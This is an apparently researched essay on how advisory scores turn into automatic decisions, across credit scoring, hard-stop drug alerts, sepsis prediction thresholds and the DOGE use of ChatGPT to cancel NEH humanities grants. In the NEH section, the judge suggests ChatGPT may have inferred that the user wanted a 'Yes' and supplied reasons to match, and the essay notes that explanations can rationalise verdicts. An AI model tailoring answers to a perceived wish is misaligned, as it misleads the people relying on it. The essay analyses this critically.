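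### The 2025 change

In 1995, a credit score below 620 meant that the lender should examine the application more closely. By the 2020s, Fannie Mae's software assessed an applicant's risk only if the applicant had a score of at least 620, or an average of at least 620 for joint applicants. The risk assessment itself did not use the credit score.

Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide Announcement (SEL-2025-09)* (2025) removed the minimum credit score for new applications in its underwriting software from 16 November 2025. Freddie Mac had made a similar change earlier that year, according to WTOP's *Fannie Mae Drops Minimum FICO Score Requirement* (2025).

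However, Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes* (2025) explain that applications must still meet a "minimum credit risk standard", which replaces the 620 rule and is based on the software's own analysis of the credit record. In its *Desktop Underwriter Credit Risk Assessment Updates*, Fannie Mae predicts a "negligible impact" on the number of applications the software approves. If that is correct, the software would have turned down nearly everyone the old minimum excluded.

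The new standard may still be fairer, because it uses more of a person's record than a single score does. But applicants cannot easily check how a proprietary model rates them, as they could with the 620 cut-off. Some lenders and loan buyers have also kept the 620 minimum. Pennymac's *Fannie Mae Minimum Credit Score Updates* (2025) adopted the change for most of the Fannie Mae loans the company buys, but still required a score of 620 for one type of refinancing.

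## What happens when clinical alerts become hard to override?

Doctors tend to dismiss most of the warnings that appear when they prescribe a drug. Some hospitals have therefore made certain warnings difficult to dismiss, which brings the advice close to a block on the order. A randomised trial of one such alert in Philadelphia ended early. The alert stopped far more risky orders than the usual practice did, but it delayed drugs that four patients needed.

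### Why doctors dismiss most alerts

Prescribing software checks each order and shows an alert if it finds a problem, such as an allergy or a harmful interaction with another drug. Clinicians override an estimated 79.8% of drug-interaction alerts, according to the pooled analysis in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025). The rate in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

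The usual explanation is *alert fatigue*, in which clinicians see so many irrelevant alerts that they stop giving any of them proper attention. Suppose a doctor sees 40 alerts a day and only two matter. Overriding is the right response to the other 38, and after a month it is a habit. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alerts make overriding automatic, so that clinicians then miss the true ones.

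A high override rate doesn't prove that clinicians are fatigued, because many overrides are correct. *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019), on the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, summarises a study in which hospital clinicians overrode nearly 340,000 alerts over three years. Nearly all overrides of duplicate-drug and allergy warnings were appropriate, but most overrides of warnings about a patient's age or kidney function were not. Making all of these alerts hard to dismiss would therefore obstruct many good prescriptions.

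In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found that only one of 22 systematic reviews gave a way to measure alert fatigue. They argue that fatigued clinicians would override every kind of alert at a similarly high rate. If clinicians respond inappropriately mainly to one kind, they may be misjudging that danger, or the alert may explain it badly. In that case, reducing the number of alerts would help little, and a clearer or firmer alert might help more. Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline.

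### The Philadelphia trial

Brian Strom, an epidemiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, and his colleagues tested a firmer alert at two academic hospitals from August 2006 to February 2007, and published the results in 2010. They picked the combination of warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to have bleeding complications. According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, Strom considered this one of the very few drug interactions that research had shown to matter, so it was a good candidate for a strong warning.

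When a clinician tried to prescribe both drugs to the same patient, the software blocked the order. Clinicians who still wanted the combination had to call the pharmacy, according to HCPLive, a medical news site. The researchers called this a "nearly hard stop" because clinicians could still override it, though the researchers had deliberately made that inconvenient.

The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to the new hard-stop alert or to the hospitals' standard practice. Penn Medicine describes the standard practice as an intervention by a pharmacist, while HCPLive describes it as a pop-up that doctors could easily dismiss. The clinicians wrote 8,826 prescriptions for one of the two drugs, and 342 of these triggered an alert. The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts in the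 hard-stop group (57.2%) and 20 of 148 in the control group (13.5%).

The university's ethics board at first refused to approve the trial because it thought the hard stop would so obviously work that leaving some patients without it would be unethical. About six months after the trial began, the board stopped it because four patients in the hard-stop group had waited for drugs they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*.

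According to Penn Medicine's announcement, the delays harmed none of the four patients. But Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom saying the alert "actually hurt people". Perhaps he counted the delays as harm.

### How an alert can succeed and still do harm

The trial probably recorded some or all of the four delays as successes. It counted a doctor's response as the desired one if the doctor gave up on the order and did not re-enter it within ten minutes, whether the patient then received a safer antibiotic or nothing at all. This measure did not include the harm to the patient over the next few days.

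If clinicians in the hard-stop group had behaved like the control group, they would have dropped about 26 of their 194 orders. They dropped 111, so the hard stop led them to drop roughly 85 more, or about 21 for each delayed treatment. If a serious bleed is as bad as one of those delays, the hard stop was worth having only if more than about 5% of those 85 orders would have caused a serious bleed. If a bleed is five times as bad, the figure falls to about 1%. The number of dropped orders doesn't show how many would have caused a bleed, so it can't establish whether the hard stop was worth having.

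The gain may also have been smaller than it looks. If a pharmacist persuaded a doctor in the control group to change the order half an hour later, that patient was just as safe, but the alert was counted as a failure because the change came after the ten-minute cutoff.

When the results came out, the two hospitals were using a different arrangement, in which a pharmacist called to discuss whether to change the prescription if someone ordered both drugs. About 300 patients a year still received both, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients. So the hospitals regularly made exceptions even for one of the best-established drug interactions.

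### What other hard stops have done

The Philadelphia result is atypical of hard stops. Researchers at Yale reviewed 32 studies of them, and most found that care improved. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* lists gains such as fewer blood clots in trauma patients and fewer unnecessary scans for back pain. Four studies compared hard stops with soft stops, which let the user continue after giving a reason. Hard stops worked better in three of them, and the fourth found no difference.

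However, none of the studies compared how often patients came to harm under the two designs, so delays like those in Philadelphia could have occurred without affecting their results.

Ten of the studies reported on users' experience, and three found that clinicians disliked the hard stops and looked for ways round them. One hospital required doctors to record the purpose of chemotherapy in a note template, and doctors avoided the template. In another study, the researchers suspected staff were entering false values to keep a hard stop from appearing. In a third, many doctors completed a compulsory pain assessment in the quickest way available, even when this left contradictory notes. A false entry may do more damage than a dismissed alert, because the next doctor will read it and other alerts may depend on it.

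Clinicians accepted hard stops more readily when they had helped design them, and one study attributed the good reception of its hard stop to how rarely it appeared. AHRQ PSNet's *A hard look at hard stops and workarounds* summarises similar advice from 2023 to involve physicians and pharmacists in the decision so that fewer people look for workarounds.

A Shanghai hospital for eye, ear, nose and throat disorders uses three strengths of alert. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed the 123,914 prescriptions that the hospital's software flagged in 2024, out of about 2.6 million.

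| Alert level | What the doctor must do | Prescriptions flagged | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 0.99% |
| Warning | Revise it or give a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise it | 3,427 | 96.91% |

The hospital did not assign the levels at random. It presumably reserved the mandatory level for the clearest mistakes, which doctors would have been more willing to correct anyway. Still, reminders that require no action from the doctor seem to have almost no effect.

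At the warning level, the software sends the doctor's written reason to a pharmacist if one is online. If the pharmacist doesn't answer within 30 seconds, the software issues the prescription. The default is therefore to let the prescription through, whereas in Philadelphia it was to block it. This protects patients from delay but makes the check weak. Pharmacists reviewed only 1,384 prescriptions in the whole year, and in 295 of those cases the time ran out. Of all the flagged prescriptions for which doctors gave a reason, 97% went ahead.

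What the software flags depends heavily on whoever writes its rules. In April 2024 pharmacists at the same hospital revised the permitted dose of a nasal spray for children aged 3 to 11. The software had been flagging two to four prescriptions a month for the wrong dose of this spray, but in May it flagged 3,022. Over the year, doctors withdrew or changed about 85% of the prescriptions it flagged this way. The new rule may well have been better for the children, but Tang and colleagues measured what happened to prescriptions, as the Philadelphia researchers had, and did not follow the patients.

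### A sepsis score whose threshold each hospital sets

Drug alerts mostly apply fixed rules. Other alerts depend on a prediction, and the hospital must decide how high the predicted risk has to be to trigger one. The most widely studied example concerns sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection in which early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a sepsis model in 2018. It scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes the hospital's threshold.

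Hundreds of hospitals adopted the first version of the Epic sepsis model, which performed poorly in outside tests. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier research on hospital inpatients, in which the model caught 33% of sepsis cases at standard thresholds and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model that hospitals can tune to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems that had each tuned it. It did better than the first version at every site. To compare the sites, the researchers calculated the threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each.

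| Health system | Threshold needed to catch 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 20% |

Michigan would have caught well under 60% of its cases if it had copied Emory's threshold of 37, and copying Michigan's 14 would have given Emory's staff many more false alarms. A hospital therefore can't safely adopt a threshold from another hospital, or from the developer, without checking it on its own patients.

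The table also shows why what staff do after an alert matters. Of every 1,000 patients in the Michigan data, about 41 developed sepsis. The alert would catch 25 of them and flag roughly 160 people who did not develop it. Asking a nurse to look at those 160 people is reasonable if there are enough nurses. Starting sepsis treatment for all of them would be a different policy, even with the same score and threshold.

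The burden is heavier than these figures suggest, because the model keeps scoring patients throughout their stay. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the untuned second version on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. They used a threshold of 25, which Epic had suggested for an initial evaluation. Counting each stay once, they found six false alerts for every true one. They found 24 for every true one when they instead assessed the score hour by hour and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours.

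Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to spare their staff. Wong and colleagues recommend this, and in their simulation an eight-hour mute greatly reduced the number of alerts, although the same share of them were false. Tuttle and colleagues found that muting made the model worse at separating patients who were about to develop sepsis from those who were not. Its score fell from 0.62 to 0.53, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. They think this is probably because an early false alarm silences a later alert that would have been correct.

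This may exaggerate the danger, because a nurse who checked a patient after the first alert may keep watching that patient. But a setting meant to reduce alert fatigue can hide the cases the alert is for, so a hospital should test the muted version before relying on it.

### When a protocol turns an alert into an order

In the cases nurses have described, the pressure to comply with sepsis alerts came from the hospital's rules about what to do after one, not from the software, which doesn't block anything.

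Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) describes a sepsis alert that Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, encountered while helping in an emergency department. An elderly woman had arrived with very low blood pressure, and when the alert appeared, the charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw that the patient had a dialysis catheter. Her kidneys were failing, so the fluid could have ended up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, but he refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered a drug that raised her blood pressure without adding fluid.

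*Nurses vs. AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, recounts a similar conflict that Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, described to the Wall Street Journal. An alert indicated that one of her patients had sepsis, but she was sure the algorithm had not accounted for the patient's leukaemia. Hospital rules required nurses to follow the protocol for any patient flagged for sepsis, and she needed a doctor's approval to depart from it.

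At a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Modesto, California, staff must evaluate every alert from a central monitoring team. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse there, estimated that about half were false and said the checks drew nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk. By that estimate, the alerts were much more accurate than the sepsis score's in any of the four health systems, which suggests that even fairly accurate alerts quickly become a burden when staff must evaluate each one.

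These are the nurses' accounts, and nobody has counted how often such conflicts occur. Hart's hospital would not discuss the case, but said AI supports its staff's judgment and does not replace it. Kaiser Permanente also said decisions remain with its care teams. Epic says studies in clinical settings found its sepsis model improved outcomes.

Strict sepsis protocols also make sense, because a nurse who wrongly dismisses an alert may delay a patient's treatment by hours. The rule at UC Davis requires a second opinion before a nurse dismisses an alert, which works well if a doctor is available within minutes. In Hart's case, the charge nurse treated the alert as final, and a physician gave a second opinion because they happened to be within earshot.

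### Two thresholds on one score

A hospital can set two thresholds instead of relying on one. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes a health system that did this for a care-management programme, which gives patients with complex illnesses extra help such as dedicated nurses. Patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for enrolment. For those above the 55th percentile, the system sent the patient's doctor background information and asked whether the programme would help.

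The score therefore triggered help automatically at the top of the scale and served as advice in the middle. Below the 55th percentile, it did not prompt anyone to consider the patient. This is a sensible way to use doctors' time, much like the careful lender who investigates only the applicants between two cut-offs. Automatically giving people help also seems safer than automatically refusing it.

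The algorithm still treated patients unfairly because it predicted how much their care would cost. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so a Black patient had to be sicker to reach the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. NaviHealth's length-of-stay estimates had a similar flaw.

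Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors could have made up some of the difference, since many of the patients who missed the automatic cut-off were referred to them. But 18.2% of the programme's patients were Black, so the doctors' judgment seems to have changed the overall mix very little. They may have had few places left to offer, or may have trusted the score.

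### When a gate is justified

Blocking an order is easiest to defend when the order is almost never right, as with a tenfold overdose. The combination of warfarin and the antibiotic was a weaker candidate for a block than it seemed, because hundreds of patients a year were taking both.

Automatic treatment for sepsis is much harder to justify, since 74% to 87% of the patients flagged in the four health systems did not develop it. By the cost rule, treating every flagged patient would still be better than treating none if a missed case were about three to seven times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, which could well be true of sepsis. But having someone examine the patient first is a better option, and doctors recognise many cases without any alert.

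When exceptions do occur, the clinician needs a way to get past the block that is fast enough for the most urgent cases. A call to the pharmacy may take two minutes on a quiet afternoon but much longer on a busy night. For drugs that can't wait, the software could release the order at once and send it to a pharmacist to check afterwards. This would weaken the block, as Shanghai's warning level suggests, because a doctor in a hurry can always type a reason. A nurse similarly needs a clear right to pause a protocol until a doctor has seen the patient, so that she can protect him without having to refuse an instruction.

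The hospital also has to find out what happens to patients after the alert, but only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed assessed clinical outcomes. UC Davis Health tested a different product, a wearable sensor called BioButton that produced alerts from patients' vital signs, alongside its existing monitors for about a year. It found no clear advantage and decided not to adopt the sensor.

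The most useful check on a hard stop is probably to follow a sample of blocked orders for several days and record what each patient received instead, and when. If the Philadelphia hospitals had installed their alert and tracked only the override rate, they would have seen a rate of about 43%, compared with 86% under standard practice, and would probably have extended the alert to other drugs. The researchers found the four delays because they were monitoring patients for harm.

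## How does a language model's answer become a decision?

The sepsis model and the credit score each had a developer who built it for one purpose and could explain what a high score meant. A general-purpose language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, has no fixed intended use. It drafts letters, writes code and answers tax questions. If someone asks it whether a job applicant would make a good manager, it will usually answer, even if nobody has tested it on that question.

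Whoever writes the prompt in effect builds the scoring tool. A hospital has to buy a sepsis score and connect it to its records, but a recruiter can make a hiring score in a minute by typing a sentence, and may not realise she has made one. Her tool has no manual, validation study or suggested threshold. The model developer's usage policies may prohibit some uses, but she can't learn from them how often a "Yes" is right.

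### From a sentence to a filter

Suppose the supermarket's recruiter asks a language model about the applicant with the gap in her work history. The model might reply that she has relevant experience, that her covering letter seems to explain the gap, and that an interview would settle the matter. The recruiter has to read this advice to use it.

To sort 1,000 applicants in a spreadsheet, the recruiter changes the prompt so that every answer must begin with "Yes" or "No". She then adds a formula that extracts the first word and a filter that hides every row without a "Yes". The model's reasons and doubts may still be in the spreadsheet, but they no longer affect which applicants she sees. "No, but only narrowly" has the same result as "No". An answer that begins "It depends" is also hidden, so she has made rejection the default for uncertain cases, perhaps without noticing.

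It also matters whether the verdict or the explanation comes first. A language model writes piece by piece, and each piece depends on what came before, so an explanation written after the verdict can't have influenced it and may only rationalise it. Many newer models work through a question before they write the visible answer, which helps, but the formula doesn't use that work either.

A yes-or-no prompt contains a threshold even without a number. "Does this application raise any concerns at all?" will produce many more flags than "Is this applicant clearly unsuitable?" Unlike a numerical cut-off, "at all" doesn't imply any particular ratio between the harm of a wrong flag and the harm of a missed problem.

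### How 1,400 humanities grants were sorted

A US court case shows in unusual detail what such a prompt can lead to. In April 2025 the government terminated more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million in total, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that supports scholars, museums and archives. Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, reconstructed the process from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony in her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026).

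NEH normally awards a grant only after outside experts, its own staff and an advisory council have considered the application. It had rarely terminated one. An official who had worked there for about two decades could recall only a couple of terminations, all because the recipient had broken the grant's terms.

In January 2025 the new president ordered agencies to end funding connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), among other subjects. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) went through the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to these subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. In March they gave the list to Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body in the president's executive office. Neither had experience managing grants or judging humanities projects.

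Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "equality" and "gay", and sorted the results under headings that included "Craziest Grants". He then used ChatGPT to look for DEI in grants that NEH staff had rated not applicable, though elsewhere in the opinion McMahon writes that Fox ran every grant through it. He submitted each short description with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin with "Yes" or "No" and then explain, all in under 120 characters.

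Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. He and Cavanaugh worked from the descriptions and never opened the applications.

The spreadsheet McMahon cites has 1,162 rows of descriptions, and she counts 1,057 grants that DOGE identified as DEI in this way and terminated. If the two figures cover the same grants, ChatGPT answered "Yes" about 91% of the time. It answered "Yes" for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, because the project celebrated the culture of the period, and for the preservation of old Boston Pops concert recordings, because they were "valuable cultural heritage".

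A museum in North Carolina won a $349,000 grant to replace its heating and air conditioning. *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum's HVAC* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes ChatGPT's explanation that better preservation would help provide "greater access to diverse audiences".

Fox copied these explanations word for word into the lists he used to select grants for termination, in a column headed "DEI Rationale". Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI could not be on the list of grants to keep. The government could not give McMahon a single example of Fox disagreeing with one of ChatGPT's explanations and sparing the grant.

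When ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a grant that staff had rated not applicable, its answer contradicted people who knew the agency's work. Such a disagreement is usually a good reason to read the grant's file, but DOGE let the model's answer override the staff's rating.

### The signature on the letters

Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman, received the lists but did not know that ChatGPT had written the reasons, some of which puzzled him. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that DOGE should let a project continue if its rationale showed no DEI component, but acknowledged in the same email that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

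DOGE staff drafted the termination letters, which went out under McDonald's name from an address outside the agency. McDonald testified that he had not typed the signature himself. He also testified that he made the final decisions, and the government maintained this throughout the case. McMahon found that emails from the time contradicted this claim, and that McDonald's disagreement had changed nothing.

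The version of the letter that McMahon reproduces says that NEH was redirecting its funds to further the president's agenda. It doesn't mention DEI or ChatGPT, so a museum director who received it had no reason to reply that an air conditioner has little to do with diversity.

The court also nearly missed ChatGPT's role. The government first produced 27 documents as the complete record of the decision, and none mentioned AI. The prompts and spreadsheets appeared only after McMahon ordered a fuller search, which turned up about 3,700 more documents. A prompt may leave no trace outside one person's files, whereas a hospital that buys a sepsis model has a contract and an installation to show for it.

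### How much did ChatGPT decide?

ChatGPT was only one of several influences on the cancellations. DOGE's lists of grants to cancel had about 1,477 entries, roughly 420 of which had no DEI label. McMahon found that DOGE selected those grants because the previous administration had awarded them. In the email, which Rogelberg quotes more fully, McDonald also wrote that DOGE wanted to cancel grants to help reduce the deficit.

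A "Yes" was therefore enough to end a grant. If ChatGPT answered "No" for about 105 grants, most of those must have ended too, because only about 40 grants survived in total. Many of the 1,057 would probably have ended even if Fox had never used ChatGPT. He testified that he used it to highlight why a grant might relate to DEI, which suggests he wanted its reasons at least as much as its "Yes" or "No".

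So the case is good evidence of how a chatbot's answer can lead to a termination letter without anyone checking whether the answer makes sense. It is much weaker evidence that the chatbot chose which grants to cancel, even though it first appears to show that.

McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted a "Yes", and supplied reasons for that answer. This is possible, but the words "at all" may be enough to explain the result, since almost any humanities project has some connection to culture or identity. Rogelberg also reports that ChatGPT flagged only two of 11 grants for heating and air-conditioning equipment. If it had simply been producing the answer that seemed to be wanted, it could have given a reason to flag the other nine.

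### The argument that it was ChatGPT's doing

The government defended the terminations as a lawful way to carry out the president's orders and reduce spending. It also argued that any viewpoint discrimination in the labels came from ChatGPT and not from the government.

McMahon rejected this argument on 7 May 2026. She treated the labels as the government's own because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. She compared the argument to a lawyer filing a brief full of invented cases and blaming the AI that wrote it.

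She ruled the terminations unlawful on three grounds: they penalised grant holders for the views their projects seemed to express, they used characteristics such as race, religion and sex to select projects, and DOGE had no legal authority over NEH's grants. Two projects illustrate the second ground. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans and "No" for a programme for veterans in West Texas, with the explanation that it "focuses on veterans".

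None of the three grounds makes sorting grants with a chatbot unlawful in itself. The plaintiffs also argued that cancelling grants in bulk without considering each one was arbitrary, but McMahon did not decide that claim. On her reasoning, a more careful prompt would not have saved the terminations, because DOGE would still have lacked the authority to make them, and a model that recognised DEI perfectly would still have singled out the disfavoured views, only more accurately.

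Her order cancels the termination notices but does not require immediate payment. The government appealed on 6 July, according to the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs. The government must comply with the ruling during the appeal, and NEH has begun to restore the grants, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026).

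The method extended beyond grants. *A Judicial Wakeup Call on Government by AI*, a critical commentary from Tech Policy Press, describes a closely related DOGE effort to use language models to undo large numbers of regulations with barely any human oversight. Short answers would probably leave out even more about regulations, because a regulation can run to hundreds of pages and one exception may matter more than the rest.

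### Can a model's number support a threshold?

A deployer who finds "Yes" and "No" too crude can ask for a number, such as the percentage chance that an applicant will make a good manager. The model produces "85%" the same way it produces any other text, so the figure may not be the calibrated probability that the cost rule requires. The deployer has to check such figures against known outcomes.

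Some developers also let deployers see the probability that the model gave to each possible next word. A probability of 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.1 for "No" gives the deployer a finer score than the word alone. But this score measures how likely the word was to follow that particular prompt, so it depends on the prompt's phrasing as well as on the applicant.

A deployer that has those outcomes can recalibrate either number like any other score. Fox's question had no such outcomes, because no later event reveals whether a grant related to DEI. The best available test would have been to compare ChatGPT's answers with those of several informed people who had classified a sample of the grants from the full applications. If those people had disagreed with one another, the question would have been too vague to automate.

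Stated percentages also tend to bunch on round numbers, as people's guesses do. Suppose a model rates the supermarket's 1,000 applicants as follows.

| Stated chance of success | Applicants |
|---|---|
| 70% | 150 |
| 75% | 180 |
| 80% | 240 |
| 85% | 310 |
| 90% | 120 |

Cut-offs from 81 to 85 all let through 430 people, but a cut-off of 86 lets through only 120. A recruiter with time for 200 interviews can't get close to that number by moving the threshold. Raising it from 85 to 86 excludes 310 people who all got the same score from the model.

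The answer can also vary even when the case is the same, because many products choose each word partly at random. Privacy International found similar variation when its test CV received different scores for identical jobs. Suppose a model answers "Yes" to a borderline application 60% of the time. A single run then has a 40% chance of rejecting the applicant. Taking the majority of three independent runs only reduces this to about 35%. For an application that gets a "Yes" 90% of the time, majority voting cuts the risk from 10% to about 3%.

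Repetition therefore helps most where the model was already fairly consistent. In borderline cases, it is useful mainly because the answers disagree, which shows the deployer which files a person should read. Rewording the question can also reveal these files. If a model answers "Yes" both when asked whether a project relates to DEI and when asked whether it is unrelated to DEI, the deployer shouldn't rely on either answer. But a model can be consistently wrong, so agreement between runs doesn't show that an answer is right.

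### When the model changes

The effect of a threshold also depends on the version of the model. Suppose the benefits office refuses every claim that a model rates at 80 or above for fraud, and refuses 100 of every 1,000 claims as a result. The developer then releases a new version that ranks the claims in the same order but scores each one five points higher. If 120 claims used to score 75, they now score 80, and the office refuses 220 instead of 100.

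No error message appears, because 80 is still a valid number and the filter still works. A test of how well the model ranks claims would also show no change. Only the office knows that 80 means refusal, and the new version may even be better by most measures, so the developer has no particular reason to warn anyone.

A change in a model's style can do as much damage as a change in its judgment. If the new version begins its answers with "Based on the information provided" instead of "Yes", a formula that checks the first word for "Yes" won't find it. A fraud filter that flags only "Yes" answers would then pass every claim, and the recruiter's spreadsheet would drop every applicant. The recruiter would probably notice an empty list quickly, but the benefits office might take much longer to notice that it had stopped finding fraud. If only one answer in ten began differently, either fault could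 last for months.

Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equal treatment either. Suppose the office tests both versions on 500 claims with known outcomes, and each gets 90% right, making 50 mistakes. If those mistakes fall on entirely different claims, 100 of the 500 claimants, or one in five, would get a different decision under the new version.

A deployer can protect itself by keeping a set of past cases with known answers, running the old and new versions on it before switching, and comparing the individual decisions as well as the totals. It also needs to know when a switch is coming. Some developers let customers stay on a fixed version for a time. But a chat product may change without the user doing anything, so an employee who pastes the same prompt into it every Monday may be using a different classifier from one week to the next.

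## How can a developer detect that its advice is being applied automatically?

A developer that sells a score as advice rarely sees customers use it. How much the developer can find out depends mainly on whose computers run the product and where the customer's staff record their decisions.

The developer has the most evidence when it hosts the product and the deployer's staff record their decisions in it. If the supermarket's hiring tool worked this way, the developer's servers would hold each applicant's score, the times the recruiter opened files, and the outcome.

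Other developers offer a language model through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests straight to the model. They receive the requests and produce the answers, but don't see what the customer does with them. The same is true of chat products. OpenAI could at most have seen Fox's question about each humanities grant and ChatGPT's reply, not the termination letters.

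If the deployer runs the software on its own machines, or runs a model from its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the developer sees only what the deployer sends it.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of monitoring systemic oversight. A developer looks for patterns across many cases and can then change the product or the way people work with it. A radiologist who corrects one patient's report, by contrast, is overseeing the software in real time.

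### What a low override rate can mean

The obvious first check is the override rate, but the Polish job centres mentioned earlier show how hard it is to interpret. The algorithm put roughly a third of unemployed people in the lowest of its three profiles, where they could get almost no help. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that counsellors changed the result in 0.58% of cases, although 49.3% of counsellors had changed at least one.

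The staff left the results alone despite dissatisfaction with the system. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites a government evaluation in which 44% of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. But counsellors were short of time, and anyone who changed a profile had to type a justification and saw a warning that the software recorded every change.

The 0.58% also leaves out much of the counsellors' influence. Counsellors entered 16 of the algorithm's 24 inputs after an interview, choosing from fixed lists. The list of 22 obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so one counsellor ticked "too much competition" for some homeless people and "lack of job-seeking skills" for others. Another approach was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in the lowest profile whatever the score. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska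 and Zieleńska, 2022) describes how staff worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it. If a counsellor picks answers with a profile in mind, the log will record her as agreeing with the computer.

Practice also varied between offices. AlgorithmWatch reports that in many areas the computer's result was effectively the decision, while in others it was one part of a broader assessment. A developer should therefore calculate the rate for each office separately. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) sorts the influences on this kind of oversight into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology, of which a developer directly controls only technology.

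A low rate of changes is more informative if the developer knows roughly how often its model is wrong. Suppose the Polish algorithm put one person in ten in the wrong profile. Even if every recorded change corrected a mistake, only 5.8% of the mistakes were fixed. If the algorithm was wrong about only one person in 200, the same number of changes could have fixed them all.

A high override rate doesn't prove that the review is good either. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) studied bail decisions and found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges were no better than chance at choosing which recommendations to override.

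### Score bands, opened files and time

Breaking the override rate down by score can reveal a cutoff that is being applied automatically, even when the overall rate does not. Take the hiring manager from the earlier example, who has 400 candidates, 100 of them green. Suppose she overrides the software for eight greens and for none of the other 300. Her overall rate is 2%, the same as if her overrides were spread evenly across all the candidates, but no low scorer has benefited from her judgment.

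A reviewer who accepts every recommended rejection may be right about the lowest scorers, who could be the clearest cases. Decisions just below the cut-off are better evidence of whether the advice is being applied automatically, because a careful reviewer should disagree more often there. If a deployer has rejected thousands of people in that range without a single override, good advice is unlikely to be the reason.

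A hosted product can also record whether anyone opened a case's file. An unopened file is strong evidence that nobody judged the case, unless the deployer's staff read the documents elsewhere, such as in an exported folder of CVs. An opened file is much weaker evidence of review, because some software opens the next case automatically, so a reviewer who only clicks "reject" will appear to have opened every file.

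Time per case has a similar weakness. A reviewer may leave a file on the screen during lunch, so a long time doesn't show that they read it. A very short time can prove that they didn't, because nobody reads a 12-page file in four seconds, but some simple checks do take only seconds. In Poland, 69% of the interviews in 2015 took at most four minutes, or about 15 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska infer that counsellors did not ask some of the questions directly.

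Even without logs, a developer can estimate whether proper review is possible. If a deployer requests 400 scores a day and a fair reading takes five minutes, reviewing them all would take about 33 hours a day, more than two full-time reviewers can provide. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar limit at the AI company, where even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents produce. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents. A deployer might use similar tools, or have more reviewers than the developer knows about, so the estimate is a reason to ask how the scores are reviewed.

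### Looking for a jump

A developer with data on outcomes can search for the cut-off itself using the *discontinuity test*, which compares the rate of bad outcomes just below and just above a suspected cut-off. A careful reviewer will usually treat scores of 79 and 80 much alike because the cases are similar, but a rule that refuses every claim scoring 80 or above treats them very differently.

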